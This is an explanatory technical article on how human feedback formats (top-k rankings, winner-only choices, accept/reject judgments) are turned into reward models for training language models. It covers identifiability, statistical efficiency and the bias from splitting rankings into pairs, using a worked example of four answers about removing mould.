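# Partial rankings and acceptability judgments in human feedback

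## How human judgments are turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. It works partly because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

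A labeler is a person who judges answers to a request, called a prompt. The answers that a labeler sees together for one prompt form a menu. A reward model is a program that learns from many such judgments to give any answer a numerical score, which then guides training. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the designer's objective. How good the proxy is depends partly on what the designer asked the labelers to record, and labelers often record much less than a full ranking of the menu.

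### Seven ways to judge four answers

Suppose a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom ceiling, and a model writes four answers. Answer A gives a method that works and tells the user to open a window. Answer B gives the same method without mentioning the window. Answer C only tells the user to call a professional. Answer D recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a poisonous gas. One labeler ranks them A, B, C, D, and would accept only A and B. The table shows what that labeler would record in each format. Four answers make six pairs, so the number of pairs whose order a record determines roughly measures how much ordering it contains.

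| Format | Record for this menu | Pairs settled, of six | Information on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (only A and B shown) | A over B | 1 | None |
| Winner-only | A | 3 | None |
| Top-2 ranking | A, then B | 5 | None |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 6 | None |
| Ranking stopped at will | A, then B, then a stop | 5, if the unlisted answers are worse | None directly |
| Accept/reject for each answer | Accept A and B, reject C and D | 4 | All four answers |
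| Winner, with "reject all" on offer | A | 3 | A is acceptable |

A top-2 ranking is one case of a top-k ranking, in which the labeler orders the best k of the m answers and leaves the rest unordered below them. A ranking that the labeler can stop at any point may look the same, but the labeler chooses its length, whereas the designer fixes the length of a top-k ranking. The labeler may have stopped because they were tired, or because C and D were both so bad that ordering them seemed pointless. Both kinds are censored rankings, meaning rankings with some of the comparisons hidden.

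Accept/reject judgments order fewer pairs than a top-2 ranking does, since they leave A and B unordered, but they show which items the labeler finds acceptable. A "reject all" option gives a coarser version of the same information. On this menu the labeler picks A, which doesn't show whether B is acceptable. On a menu with only C and D, the labeler would choose "reject all", which shows that neither is acceptable. Economists who design surveys face the same choice of formats. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) covers surveys that ask for a single favourite product, for every product the subject prefers to receiving nothing, or for the best few of those up to a limit.

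All of these formats, or close relatives, are in use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected winner-only feedback from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who each chose one preferred answer out of four. The resulting dataset has 233,319 comparisons. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chat products collect something like an accept/reject judgment on a single answer.

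In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but adds that almost everyone reduces judgments to a chosen and a rejected answer before training on them. Absolute judgments, such as "both are bad", tend to disappear at that step, though they are not rare. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of votes between pairs of models, 17.0% of all votes were "both are bad", nearly as many as the 18.7% that were ties. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build browser games, counts both a "both bad" vote and a tie as half a win for each side, so a vote on two broken games affects the scores in the same way as a vote on two equally excellent ones. Labelers for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could choose "Neither response is valid", but its makers dropped those samples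 before training, as Rho and Lee (2025) note in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*.

### From records to a trained system

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded judgment, the training procedure computes scores for the answers involved and adjusts the model so that the judgment becomes more probable under those scores. Developers can then use the finished reward model in several ways. In the InstructGPT project, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. Because a language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model. In symbols, the procedure maximizes

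$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

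Other uses skip reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling starts the same way but then trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives an example in which four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the answer that scored 0.7 goes into the training data. Because best-of-N always returns an answer, it can choose the least bad of many unacceptable ones, which is Rho and Lee's complaint about it.

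### A model of the labeler

Labelers disagree with each other, and one labeler may judge the same menu differently on another day. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A learner therefore needs some account of how a fixed quality produces a variable judgment, and the standard account is the random utility model. Each answer has a utility $r(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes directly and that the reward model tries to estimate. When the labeler looks at the menu, random noise perturbs each utility:

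$$U_i = r(x,y_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The labeler then judges by the noisy values $U_i$. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) describes a feedback format as a filter on these values. The full-ranking filter outputs their order, and the winner-only filter outputs only the largest. The other formats can be described the same way. In an accept/reject judgment, the labeler compares each noisy value with an acceptability threshold $c(x)$. Rho and Lee treat "reject all" as an outside option, an extra item on the menu whose utility is that threshold.

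The shape of the noise determines the probabilities. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the chance that the labeler prefers one answer to another has a simple form, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the four bathroom answers have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the gap between A and B is 1, so the labeler prefers A with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. The gap between A and D is 3, which raises the probability to about 95%. About one labeler in twenty would still put the poisonous advice ahead of the good answer, because the noise in the model represents carelessness as well as honest differences of opinion.

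The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the labeler's choice. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

For rankings of more than two answers, the same Gumbel noise gives the Plackett–Luce model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents it as a series of choices: the labeler picks the best answer, then the best of what remains, and so on down. With the answers numbered in the order of the ranking,

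$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

In the example, the exponentials of the four utilities are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. The labeler picks A first with probability 7.39/11.48, or 64%. Of the remaining three, B comes next with probability 67%, and C then beats D with probability 73%. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 31% for the full ranking A, B, C, D. The first probability alone gives 64% for the winner-only record A, and the product of the first two gives 43% for the top-2 ranking A, B. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

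Both models make a strong assumption called Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds between two answers do not depend on which other answers are shown. The labeler favours A over B by 2.72 to 1 whether or not C and D are present. The axiom also implies that one score per item should predict every head-to-head result, but real votes depart from this. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. The answers shown to a labeler often come from a single model, so they may be near-copies too. However,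 Bakshi and colleagues fitted scores to whole models, and the size of the error could be quite different for individual answers. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard order, which suggests that the order of the scores is more reliable than the exact odds.

### Identified, and estimated precisely

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under a stated model. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) gives the formal condition that different parameters must produce different distributions over samples. If two sets of utilities lead to the same probabilities for every possible judgment, no amount of labeling will distinguish them.

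*Preselection Bandits* (2019) notes, for example, that multiplying every strength $e^{r}$ by the same positive constant leaves the Plackett–Luce model unchanged. This multiplication adds a constant to every utility $r$. Labelers would produce the same rankings at the same rates whether the bathroom answers had utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 or of 12, 11, 10 and 9. Rankings therefore identify the gaps between utilities but not their absolute level, so a learner cannot determine from rankings alone whether an answer's utility is above or below $c(x)$.

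The missing level also matters in ordinary practice. One version of rejection sampling in Lambert's lecture pools the scores from all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring answers overall. In a worked example with five prompts, one prompt contributes two answers and another contributes none. This selection compares scores across prompts, but the labelers only compared answers within a prompt. The reward model still outputs some level for each prompt, but that level comes from how the network generalizes, and no judgment in the data determines it.

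Identification also depends on the assumed model. A win rate of 73% implies a utility gap of 1 if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, but a different gap if it follows another distribution. Alovisetti and colleagues recover the order of the answers under weaker assumptions. They don't need to know the noise distribution, provided it belongs to the broad log-concave class and its variance is below a known bound.

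The choice of answers to compare also matters, because labelers can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown, however many judgments they make. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

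A quantity can be identified and still be very hard to estimate. Suppose 100 labelers judge the bathroom menu, and the learner wants the gap between C and D. If the labelers give full rankings, all 100 records compare the two, and about 73 put C higher. If they name only a winner, C wins about nine times and D about three, and the other 88 records have no bearing on the gap. With enough data, the ratio of C's wins to D's would converge to the right value, so winner-only feedback does identify the gap under Plackett–Luce. But matching the precision of full rankings would take roughly eight times as many judgments. Alovisetti and colleagues prove more generally that winner-only feedback is intrinsically harder to learn from, and that the bottleneck is the smallest probability with which any answer on the menu wins. In the example that answer is D, which wins 3% of the time and is also the answer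 a developer would most want to know about.

Training datasets often hold only one judgment per menu. Zhang and colleagues list one annotator per prompt for two earlier public datasets, HH and PRISM, while their own dataset has ten or more annotators on 2,582 prompts. A reward model compensates for having few judgments per menu by pooling evidence across similar prompts, which makes its estimates more precise. But if one kind of judgment cannot identify a quantity, pooling more judgments of that kind will not identify it either.

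Three questions therefore apply to any feedback format. What quantity would unlimited judgments in that format identify? How many labels and how much labeler effort does a usable estimate of that quantity require? And what must the learner assume about the judgments that labelers did not make? A labeler who stops after judging A and B may have stopped because of what C and D were like.

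## How much a top-k ranking reveals compared with a full ranking

If the Plackett–Luce model is right, a learner with unlimited winner-only judgments can work out every utility gap between answers on the menu, so unlimited full rankings would add nothing. The length of the ranking then affects only how many judgments a good estimate takes. Shorter rankings require more judgments, mostly to estimate the utilities of bad answers, and they make the learner's conclusions depend more on the model's assumptions.

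### The likelihood of a ranking that stops early

A labeler who ranks only k answers has made only the first k of the successive picks that the Plackett–Luce model describes. The probability of a top-k ranking is therefore the first k factors of the full product, as Zhao and Xia (2019) write it in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_k \succ \text{others} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

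Setting k = 1 gives the winner-only probability, and k = m − 1 gives the probability of the full ranking, since only one answer is left for last place. The sums in the denominators include the answers that the labeler never ranked, which is how those answers affect the estimate.

A learner can use the formula only if the dataset records which answers the labeler could choose from. Suppose a record shows only that the labeler chose B. If A was also available, the labeler passed over a better answer, which is strong evidence in B's favour. If the only alternative was D, almost anyone would have chosen B, so the record should barely change the estimate.

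With the menu known, winner-only judgments are enough to identify the gaps. The four bathroom answers, with utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, win 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7% and 3.2% of the time. Dividing one winning probability by another cancels the denominator, so

$$r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j) = \ln \frac{P_i}{P_j}.$$

C wins 2.72 times as often as D, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is the true gap between them. The same calculation gives the gap for every other pair, so no further gaps can be identified from a longer ranking.

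Han and Xu (2023) prove in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* that, as the number of items grows, the maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true utilities however many places each labeler ranks. The result requires that the comparisons connect the items well enough and that the utilities stay within a fixed range. It also takes the number of places as given and independent of the utilities. A labeler who stops ranking because the remaining answers all look bad violates that assumption.

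### Counting the information

Fisher information measures how precise an estimate the data can support. Doubling it halves the variance of the best possible estimate.

Consider one choice among s answers, where the labeler picks answer i with probability $p_i$. The information that this choice carries about the utility of answer i is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the variance of the yes-or-no event that the labeler picks it. Adding this up over the s answers gives $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. If the answers have equal utilities, every $p_i$ is 1/s, and the total is

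$$1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

A choice between two equal answers therefore contributes 0.5, and a "choice" from a menu of one contributes nothing. The contributions of successive choices add up, because the logarithm of the likelihood has one term per choice. After the first pick m − 1 answers remain, then m − 2, so a top-k ranking of m equal answers contributes

$$I(m,k) = \sum_{s=m-k+1}^{m} \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

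For a menu of four items, the three choices contribute 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. The table gives the running totals for menus of four and nine items, the smallest and largest that the InstructGPT labelers ranked.

| Places ranked | Menu of four | Share of full ranking | Menu of nine | Share of full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 39% | 0.89 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 74% | 1.76 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 100% | 2.62 | 42% |
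| 5 | – | – | 4.25 | 69% |
| All | 1.92 | 100% | 6.17 | 100% |

A single total is enough to describe the information here because equal answers are interchangeable, so the information is spread evenly over all the gaps between their scores. With 100 judgments of four equal answers, the standard error of any gap (roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is 0.28 for winner-only feedback, 0.21 for top-2 rankings and 0.18 for full rankings.

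Since one pair contributes 0.5, a full ranking of nine answers is worth about 12.3 independent pair judgments. The ranking orders all 36 pairs, but these orderings are far from independent. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, and reading A too generously affects all eight comparisons that involve A. When developers break the ranking into pairs, the learner counts all 36 as independent judgments and overstates the evidence almost threefold. A full ranking of four answers orders six pairs and is worth 3.8 independent judgments.

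The formula also implies that naming the winner among m options always gives less information than two judgments of evenly matched pairs, because 1 − 1/m is 1/2 for a pair and stays below 1 however large m is. Naming the winner among nine options gives as much information as about 1.8 such judgments.

### The same count from an error bound

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) arrive at the same quantity in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. They consider a large collection of items, such as films, from which each user ranks a small subset. Suppose there are q items in the collection and n users who each rank m of them in full. Their version of the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the accuracy of unbiased estimates, says that in the worst case the total squared error is at least

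$$\frac{(q-1)^2}{nm}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\ell}\right)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying the expression in brackets by m gives $m - \sum 1/\ell$, which is the sum of 1 − 1/ℓ from ℓ = 1 to m. This is 1.92 for a menu of four and 6.17 for a menu of nine. These values match the full-ranking totals in the table because the proof evaluates the information at equal utilities. The top-k totals follow from Han and Xu's variance formula, which has one positive term for each place recorded. At equal utilities, adding those terms over the answers on a menu gives $I(m,k)$.

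Hajek and colleagues simulated how the length of a ranking affects error when the total number of items shown stays fixed. They generated full rankings of 1,024 items and split them into rankings of smaller and smaller random subsets. Going from complete rankings to pairs raised the squared error by a factor of about 4 when all utilities were equal, as the bound predicts, and by about 6 when the utilities ranged from −2 to 2. Per answer shown, a pair yields 0.25 units of information, a full ranking of four yields 0.48, and a full ranking of nine yields 0.69. These figures don't account for the labeler's effort, which may well grow faster than the number of answers.

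The bound also depends on which items the users compare. Hajek and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that some user has ranked together, giving the line more weight if more users have done so. If the graph is in two separate pieces, the error bound is infinite, because rankings within one piece can't show how its items compare with those in the other. A weakly connected graph is nearly as bad, because all the evidence about the gap between its two halves comes from the few users who ranked items from both. The spectral gap, written λ₂, measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero for a graph in separate pieces and grows as the links between weakly connected parts get stronger.

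The upper bound on the estimation error shrinks as λ₂ grows, and assigning items to users at random makes λ₂ about as large as the number of judgments allows. The total squared error is then at most of order $q^2 \log q/(nm)$, or $q \log q/(nm)$ per item, so the average error vanishes if each item appears in somewhat more than log q rankings. Random assignment is close to the best possible, because no assignment can make the average error vanish if the appearances per item stay below some fixed number.

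In human feedback for language models, however, labelers usually rank several answers to one prompt, as in the InstructGPT project and the setting studied in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023). They don't compare answers to different prompts, so the comparison graph has a separate piece for each prompt. The reward model connects these pieces only by generalizing from one prompt to another. The 2023 paper notes that its results extend to menus containing answers to different prompts. Such menus would connect the pieces if labelers could make sense of the comparisons, but even a connected graph leaves the overall level of the utilities undetermined.

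### Where the precision goes

Equal utilities make counting easy, but a developer needs little help with a menu of equally good answers. On the bathroom menu, the same information calculation gives very different results for different gaps. The true gaps between A and B and between C and D are both 1. With 100 judgments, the standard errors are approximately:

| Record | Gap between A and B | Gap between C and D |
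|---|---|---|
| Winner-only | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Top-2 ranking | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Full ranking | 0.20 | 0.22 |

For the two good answers, a top-2 ranking is practically as good as a full one. For the two bad answers, the learner would need nearly three times as many top-2 rankings, or about nine times as many winner-only judgments, to match the precision of full rankings. (Counting only the judgments that compare C with D directly gives a ratio of about eight. Full rankings also help indirectly, by comparing both answers with A and B.)

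After 100 people have judged a single menu, a standard error of 0.65 on a gap of 1 means there is roughly a 6% chance that the learner ranks the poisonous answer above the harmless one. With a top-2 ranking, the chance is well under 1%.

### How many judgments a correct order takes

Much of the theory addresses the slightly easier question of how many judgments a learner needs to put the items in the right order. Saha and Gopalan (2018) study this in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, for a learner that chooses which m of q items to show each time. Each item has a strength, $e^{r}$, scaled so that the best item's strength is 1. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, correctly order every pair of items whose strengths differ by at least ε.

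With winner-only feedback, the learner needs on the order of $(q/\varepsilon^2)\ln(q/\delta)$ menus, and Saha and Gopalan prove that no algorithm can improve on that order. It does not depend on the menu size m, so asking for the best of ten answers is no faster than asking for the best of two, apart from a constant factor. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reports the same for finding the single best item and calls the result surprising. It is less surprising given the information count, because naming a winner yields between 0.5 and 1 regardless of the menu's size. If the labeler ranks the top k instead, the required number of menus falls by a factor of k, so a bigger menu helps only by allowing a longer ranking.

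*Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) collects the rates for a simpler setting in which every menu shows all m items. The paper assumes Plackett–Luce strengths between 1/2 and 1. In the table, Δ is the smallest difference in strength between adjacent items in the true order, and Δ₁ is the difference between the best item and the runner-up. Every entry also has a factor of log(1/δ), and the rates leave out constants and other logarithmic factors.

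| Feedback | Judgments to learn the whole order | Judgments to find the best item |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1/Δ² | 1/Δ₁² |
| Top-k ranking | m/(kΔ²) | m/(kΔ₁²) |
| Winner-only | m/Δ² | m/Δ₁² |

For a menu of nine items, these rates suggest that one full ranking is as informative as three top-3 rankings or nine winner-only judgments. The information count, which includes the constant factors that the rates omit, gives 2.4 top-3 rankings or 6.9 winner-only judgments.

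The assumption that strengths lie between 1/2 and 1 matters more than it appears to, because it keeps utilities within 0.69 of each other, so even the worst item on the menu wins fairly often. On the same scale, the bathroom answers have strengths of 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The gap in strength is 0.63 between A and B but only 0.09 between C and D, although both gaps are the same size in utility. A learner that meets Saha and Gopalan's standard with ε = 0.1 can therefore rank the poisonous answer above the harmless one and still count as correct.

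Alovisetti and colleagues define accuracy by utility instead. The learner may misorder two items only if their utilities differ by less than ε, so mistakes among the bad items count as much as mistakes among the good ones. If V is an upper bound on the variance of the noise, full rankings require on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ judgments, and winner-only feedback requires

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

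where $P_{\min}$ is the winning probability of the item that wins least often. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, and they argue that the earlier rates avoided the $P_{\min}$ term only because errors among weak items cost almost nothing when measured in strengths.

The two sets of results agree where their assumptions overlap. If all strengths lie between 1/2 and 1, the weakest of m items wins with probability at least 1/(2m), so $1/P_{\min}$ is at most 2m. Outside that range the results diverge quickly. On the bathroom menu, $1/P_{\min}$ is 31, while m is 4. If D's utility were −3 instead of −1, D would win less than 0.5% of the time and $1/P_{\min}$ would rise to about 220. Winner-only feedback is therefore least efficient when one of the answers is very bad.

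On the bathroom menu, the labeler puts D first about 3% of the time and in one of the first two places about 10% of the time, so asking for a second place should ease the problem. Nobody has yet proved how much it helps in general, and Alovisetti and colleagues leave the corresponding rate for top-k rankings as an open question.

A developer may care less about the order than about the quality of the answers that a trained system goes on to give. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) analyse that in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, for a learner that chooses the menus it is most uncertain about and receives a full ranking of each. They measure how far the utility of the answers it finally selects falls short of the best available. With T menus of m answers each and a reward model that is linear in d features, their upper bound on the shortfall is of order

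$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{mT}},$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that become negligible as T grows. Quadrupling the menu size halves the bound. This fits the information count: a full ranking of m answers carries information nearly in proportion to m, and errors shrink with the square root of information. Earlier guarantees for ranking feedback had failed to improve with menu size, and some grew worse. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can get below the order of $d/(m\sqrt{T})$. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so the true benefit of larger menus could be greater than the upper bound suggests.

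In their experiments, the shortfall also decreased as the maximum menu size rose from 2 to 10 on synthetic data, and from 2 to 7 on two datasets of questions with candidate answers. For those two datasets, an existing reward model replaced the labelers. Unlike a program, a person may rank seven answers less reliably than two.

### What top-k rankings leave open without the model

All of these results for short rankings depend on a model of the labeler. Without any assumptions about how labelers behave, even unlimited top-2 rankings of the bathroom menu don't determine what share of labelers would put C above D. In 63% of the rankings, A and B take the first two places, so the order of C and D is missing. Another 27% put C above D, and 10% put D above C. The share could therefore be anything from 27% to 90%, depending on how the 63% would order C and D. With winner-only judgments, the range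 is 9% to 97%.

The Plackett–Luce model narrows this range to a single value, 73%, by assuming that the labelers who left C and D unranked would have ordered them with the same odds as the other labelers. Full rankings give 73% without that assumption.

The assumption could easily be wrong here. A labeler who puts D, the bleach and ammonia answer, in first or second place has probably missed the danger. Labelers who list A and B may be reading more carefully, and nearly all of them might put D last if asked. The true share would then be close to 90%, and the learner would underestimate how much worse D is. The short rankings contain evidence about C and D only from labelers who put at least one of them in the top two, and those labelers may not be representative of the rest.

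A weaker assumption is enough to recover the order, but not the size of the gap. Migali and colleagues assume "complete consensus", which means that if C belongs above D, any ranking with C above D is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. In the example, this raises the lower end of the range from 27% to 59%. Their algorithm recovers the right order from winner-only or top-k data if a strict form of this condition holds and every ranking has some chance of occurring. If they drop either assumption, they can construct two cases with different true orders but identical observations.

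The shape of the noise is also undetermined, and the size of every estimated gap depends on it. Under weak enough assumptions about the noise, even the order is in doubt. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) shows that, under a mild condition on the noise, a choice probability reveals which of two options has the higher utility, but with three or more options, different utility orders can produce the same choice shares. The shares do reveal the complete order in the classical model, where the noise terms are interchangeable between options. That interchangeability fails if, for instance, labelers disagree much more about one answer than about the others.

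A developer can sometimes detect that the Plackett–Luce model is wrong from longer rankings, but never from winner-only judgments of a single menu. The four winning shares on the bathroom menu add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. The model's four utilities have three free gaps between them, which is enough to reproduce any set of winning shares exactly. With top-2 rankings, the same three gaps must account for the frequencies of twelve possible rankings. If labelers who pick A first go on to pick B much more often than the model predicts, the developer will see the misfit. A good fit in the first two places still wouldn't show that the model holds for the last two.

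### Labelers with different tastes

The ambiguity is hardest to resolve when labelers have different underlying preferences. Suppose half of them rank the bathroom answers A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Both populations produce the same top-2 rankings, half A then B and half B then A. They also produce the same winners, in the same proportions, on every smaller menu of these answers. But in the first population, the people who prefer the answer without the safety advice also prefer the poisonous answer to the harmless one, while in the second they prefer the harmless one. Distinguishing the two populations requires rankings that continue to third place.

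This is an instance of a general problem, which is that different distributions of preferences can generate the same choice frequencies. Economists have known this since the 1990s, as *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) recalls. Restricting the preferences people are assumed to have can leave only one distribution that fits the frequencies.

Zhao and Xia study populations in which each group of labelers follows its own Plackett–Luce model. With two groups, top-3 rankings are enough to identify the groups' utilities and sizes, but top-2 rankings are not. Some mixed datasets also work, such as top-2 rankings together with pair comparisons, or winner-only judgments from menus of two, three and four. With three groups, even top-4 rankings are not enough. So the claim that winner-only and full rankings identify the same gaps holds for a population with one set of utilities.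 If there are several, the length of the ranking determines what the learner can identify, however many labels it has.

### When the aim is to avoid bad answers

These limitations are acceptable for a developer who only wants the best answer on menus like this one. The order of C and D doesn't affect whether to choose A, and a top-2 ranking measures the gap between A and B almost as well as a full ranking.

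This becomes a problem when the reward model scores answers to other prompts. On a hard prompt, the system may generate ten answers that are all about as good as C or D. Best-of-N will return the one that scores highest, and the scores will depend on what the reward model learned from the worse answers in earlier menus. Reinforcement learning depends on this too, because the system may produce many poor answers early in training, and the differences between their scores determine the direction of its updates. If the reward model was trained on winner-only judgments, it has learned those differences least precisely, and they depend most on Plackett–Luce being true.

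If labelers have time for only two decisions on a menu of four answers, the developer can ask them for the best and second-best answers or for the best and worst. Either request settles five of the six pairs, but the first leaves the two worst answers unordered, while the second leaves the two middle ones unordered. On the bathroom menu, asking for the worst answer would normally identify the one that could poison someone.

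## Training on partial rankings, and the bias from splitting them into pairs

Suppose a developer asks labelers for the best and worst answers. On the bathroom menu, the usual record is then A first, D last, and B and C in between in an unknown order. To train on such records, the developer needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's scores fit the records better. The developer can compute the probability of the whole record under the Plackett–Luce model, or break the record into pairs and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Splitting into pairs is the usual choice. It leads to the right utilities for some kinds of record, but for others, including this one, it leads to wrong utilities however much data the developer collects.

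### The exact loss, with and without a reward model

For a top-k ranking, the exact loss is the negative logarithm of the top-k probability, which has one term for each pick:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\,r(x,y_i) - \ln\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{r(x,y_j)}\Big].$$

A reward model that scores all four bathroom answers equally has a loss of ln 4 + ln 3 = 2.48 on any top-2 ranking. With the true utilities, the loss on the ranking A, B is 0.85. Training raises the score of each picked answer and lowers the scores of the answers the labeler passed over. Among the passed-over answers, those with high scores are lowered more than those with low scores.

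Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preferences, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning. That objective has an exact solution, and if $\pi$ is the language model that maximizes it, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The first term measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The second is the same for every answer to a prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible answers, but $Z(x)$ cancels because the probability of a pick depends only on score differences within a menu. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) use this cancellation to extend DPO to winner-only feedback and top-k rankings by replacing $r$ in the loss above with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.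 With a menu of two, the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

### Why some pairs mislead

Rank breaking means splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting them as if they were independent. With winner-only feedback, the learner records that the winner beat each of the other answers, so C counts as beating D whenever C wins the menu, and vice versa. C wins 2.72 times as often as D, which is exactly the odds of C against D when a labeler sees only those two. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) bounds the error. If C and D have won v menus between them, the chance that C's share of those wins exceeds its true value by η or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$. About 600 such wins are enough to keep the chance of overestimating C's share by five percentage points or more below 5%. On this menu, that takes about 5,000 judgments.

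If labelers name only the worst answer, the learner counts A over D whenever D comes last, which happens 70% of the time, and D over A whenever A comes last, which happens 0.6% of the time. The ratio is 115 to 1, but the true odds are 20 to 1. To come last, A has to lose to B and C as well as to D, so the count misses most cases where a labeler would put D above A. With more data, the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

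D also has to beat three answers to be ranked first in a menu, but this causes no bias. By Luce's choice axiom, the ratio between two answers' chances of being ranked first doesn't depend on the other answers in the menu. The same isn't true of their chances of being ranked last, because the model assumes that the labeler builds the ranking from the top down.

The table shows the gap between A and D that a learner would estimate from unlimited data if it weighted every pair equally. The true gap is 3.

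| Record | Pairs that the learner fits | Estimated gap between A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | All six | 3.0 |
| Top-2 ranking | Five | 3.0 |
| Winner-only | Three | 3.0 |
| Best and worst | Five | 3.2 |
| Best two, in no order | Four | 3.6 |
| Worst only | Three | 4.7 |
| Full ranking, cut to the top answer over the bottom one | One | 5.6 |

The last row covers the shortcut of keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies do this after scoring several answers with a reward model. If the label noise follows the Plackett–Luce model, this nearly doubles the gap, because a record of D over A now requires D to come first and A to come last in the same ranking.

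All seven rows have the answers in the right order, which is enough for best-of-N sampling. Stretched gaps between scores matter more in reinforcement learning, which balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stretching the gaps has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

### Which pairs a learner may use

Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out which ways of splitting a ranking into pairs are consistent, meaning that the estimates converge to the true utilities, whatever those are. Khetan and Oh (2016) state the rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. If the learner compares an answer with one lower-ranked answer, it must compare that answer with all lower-ranked answers and weight those comparisons equally.

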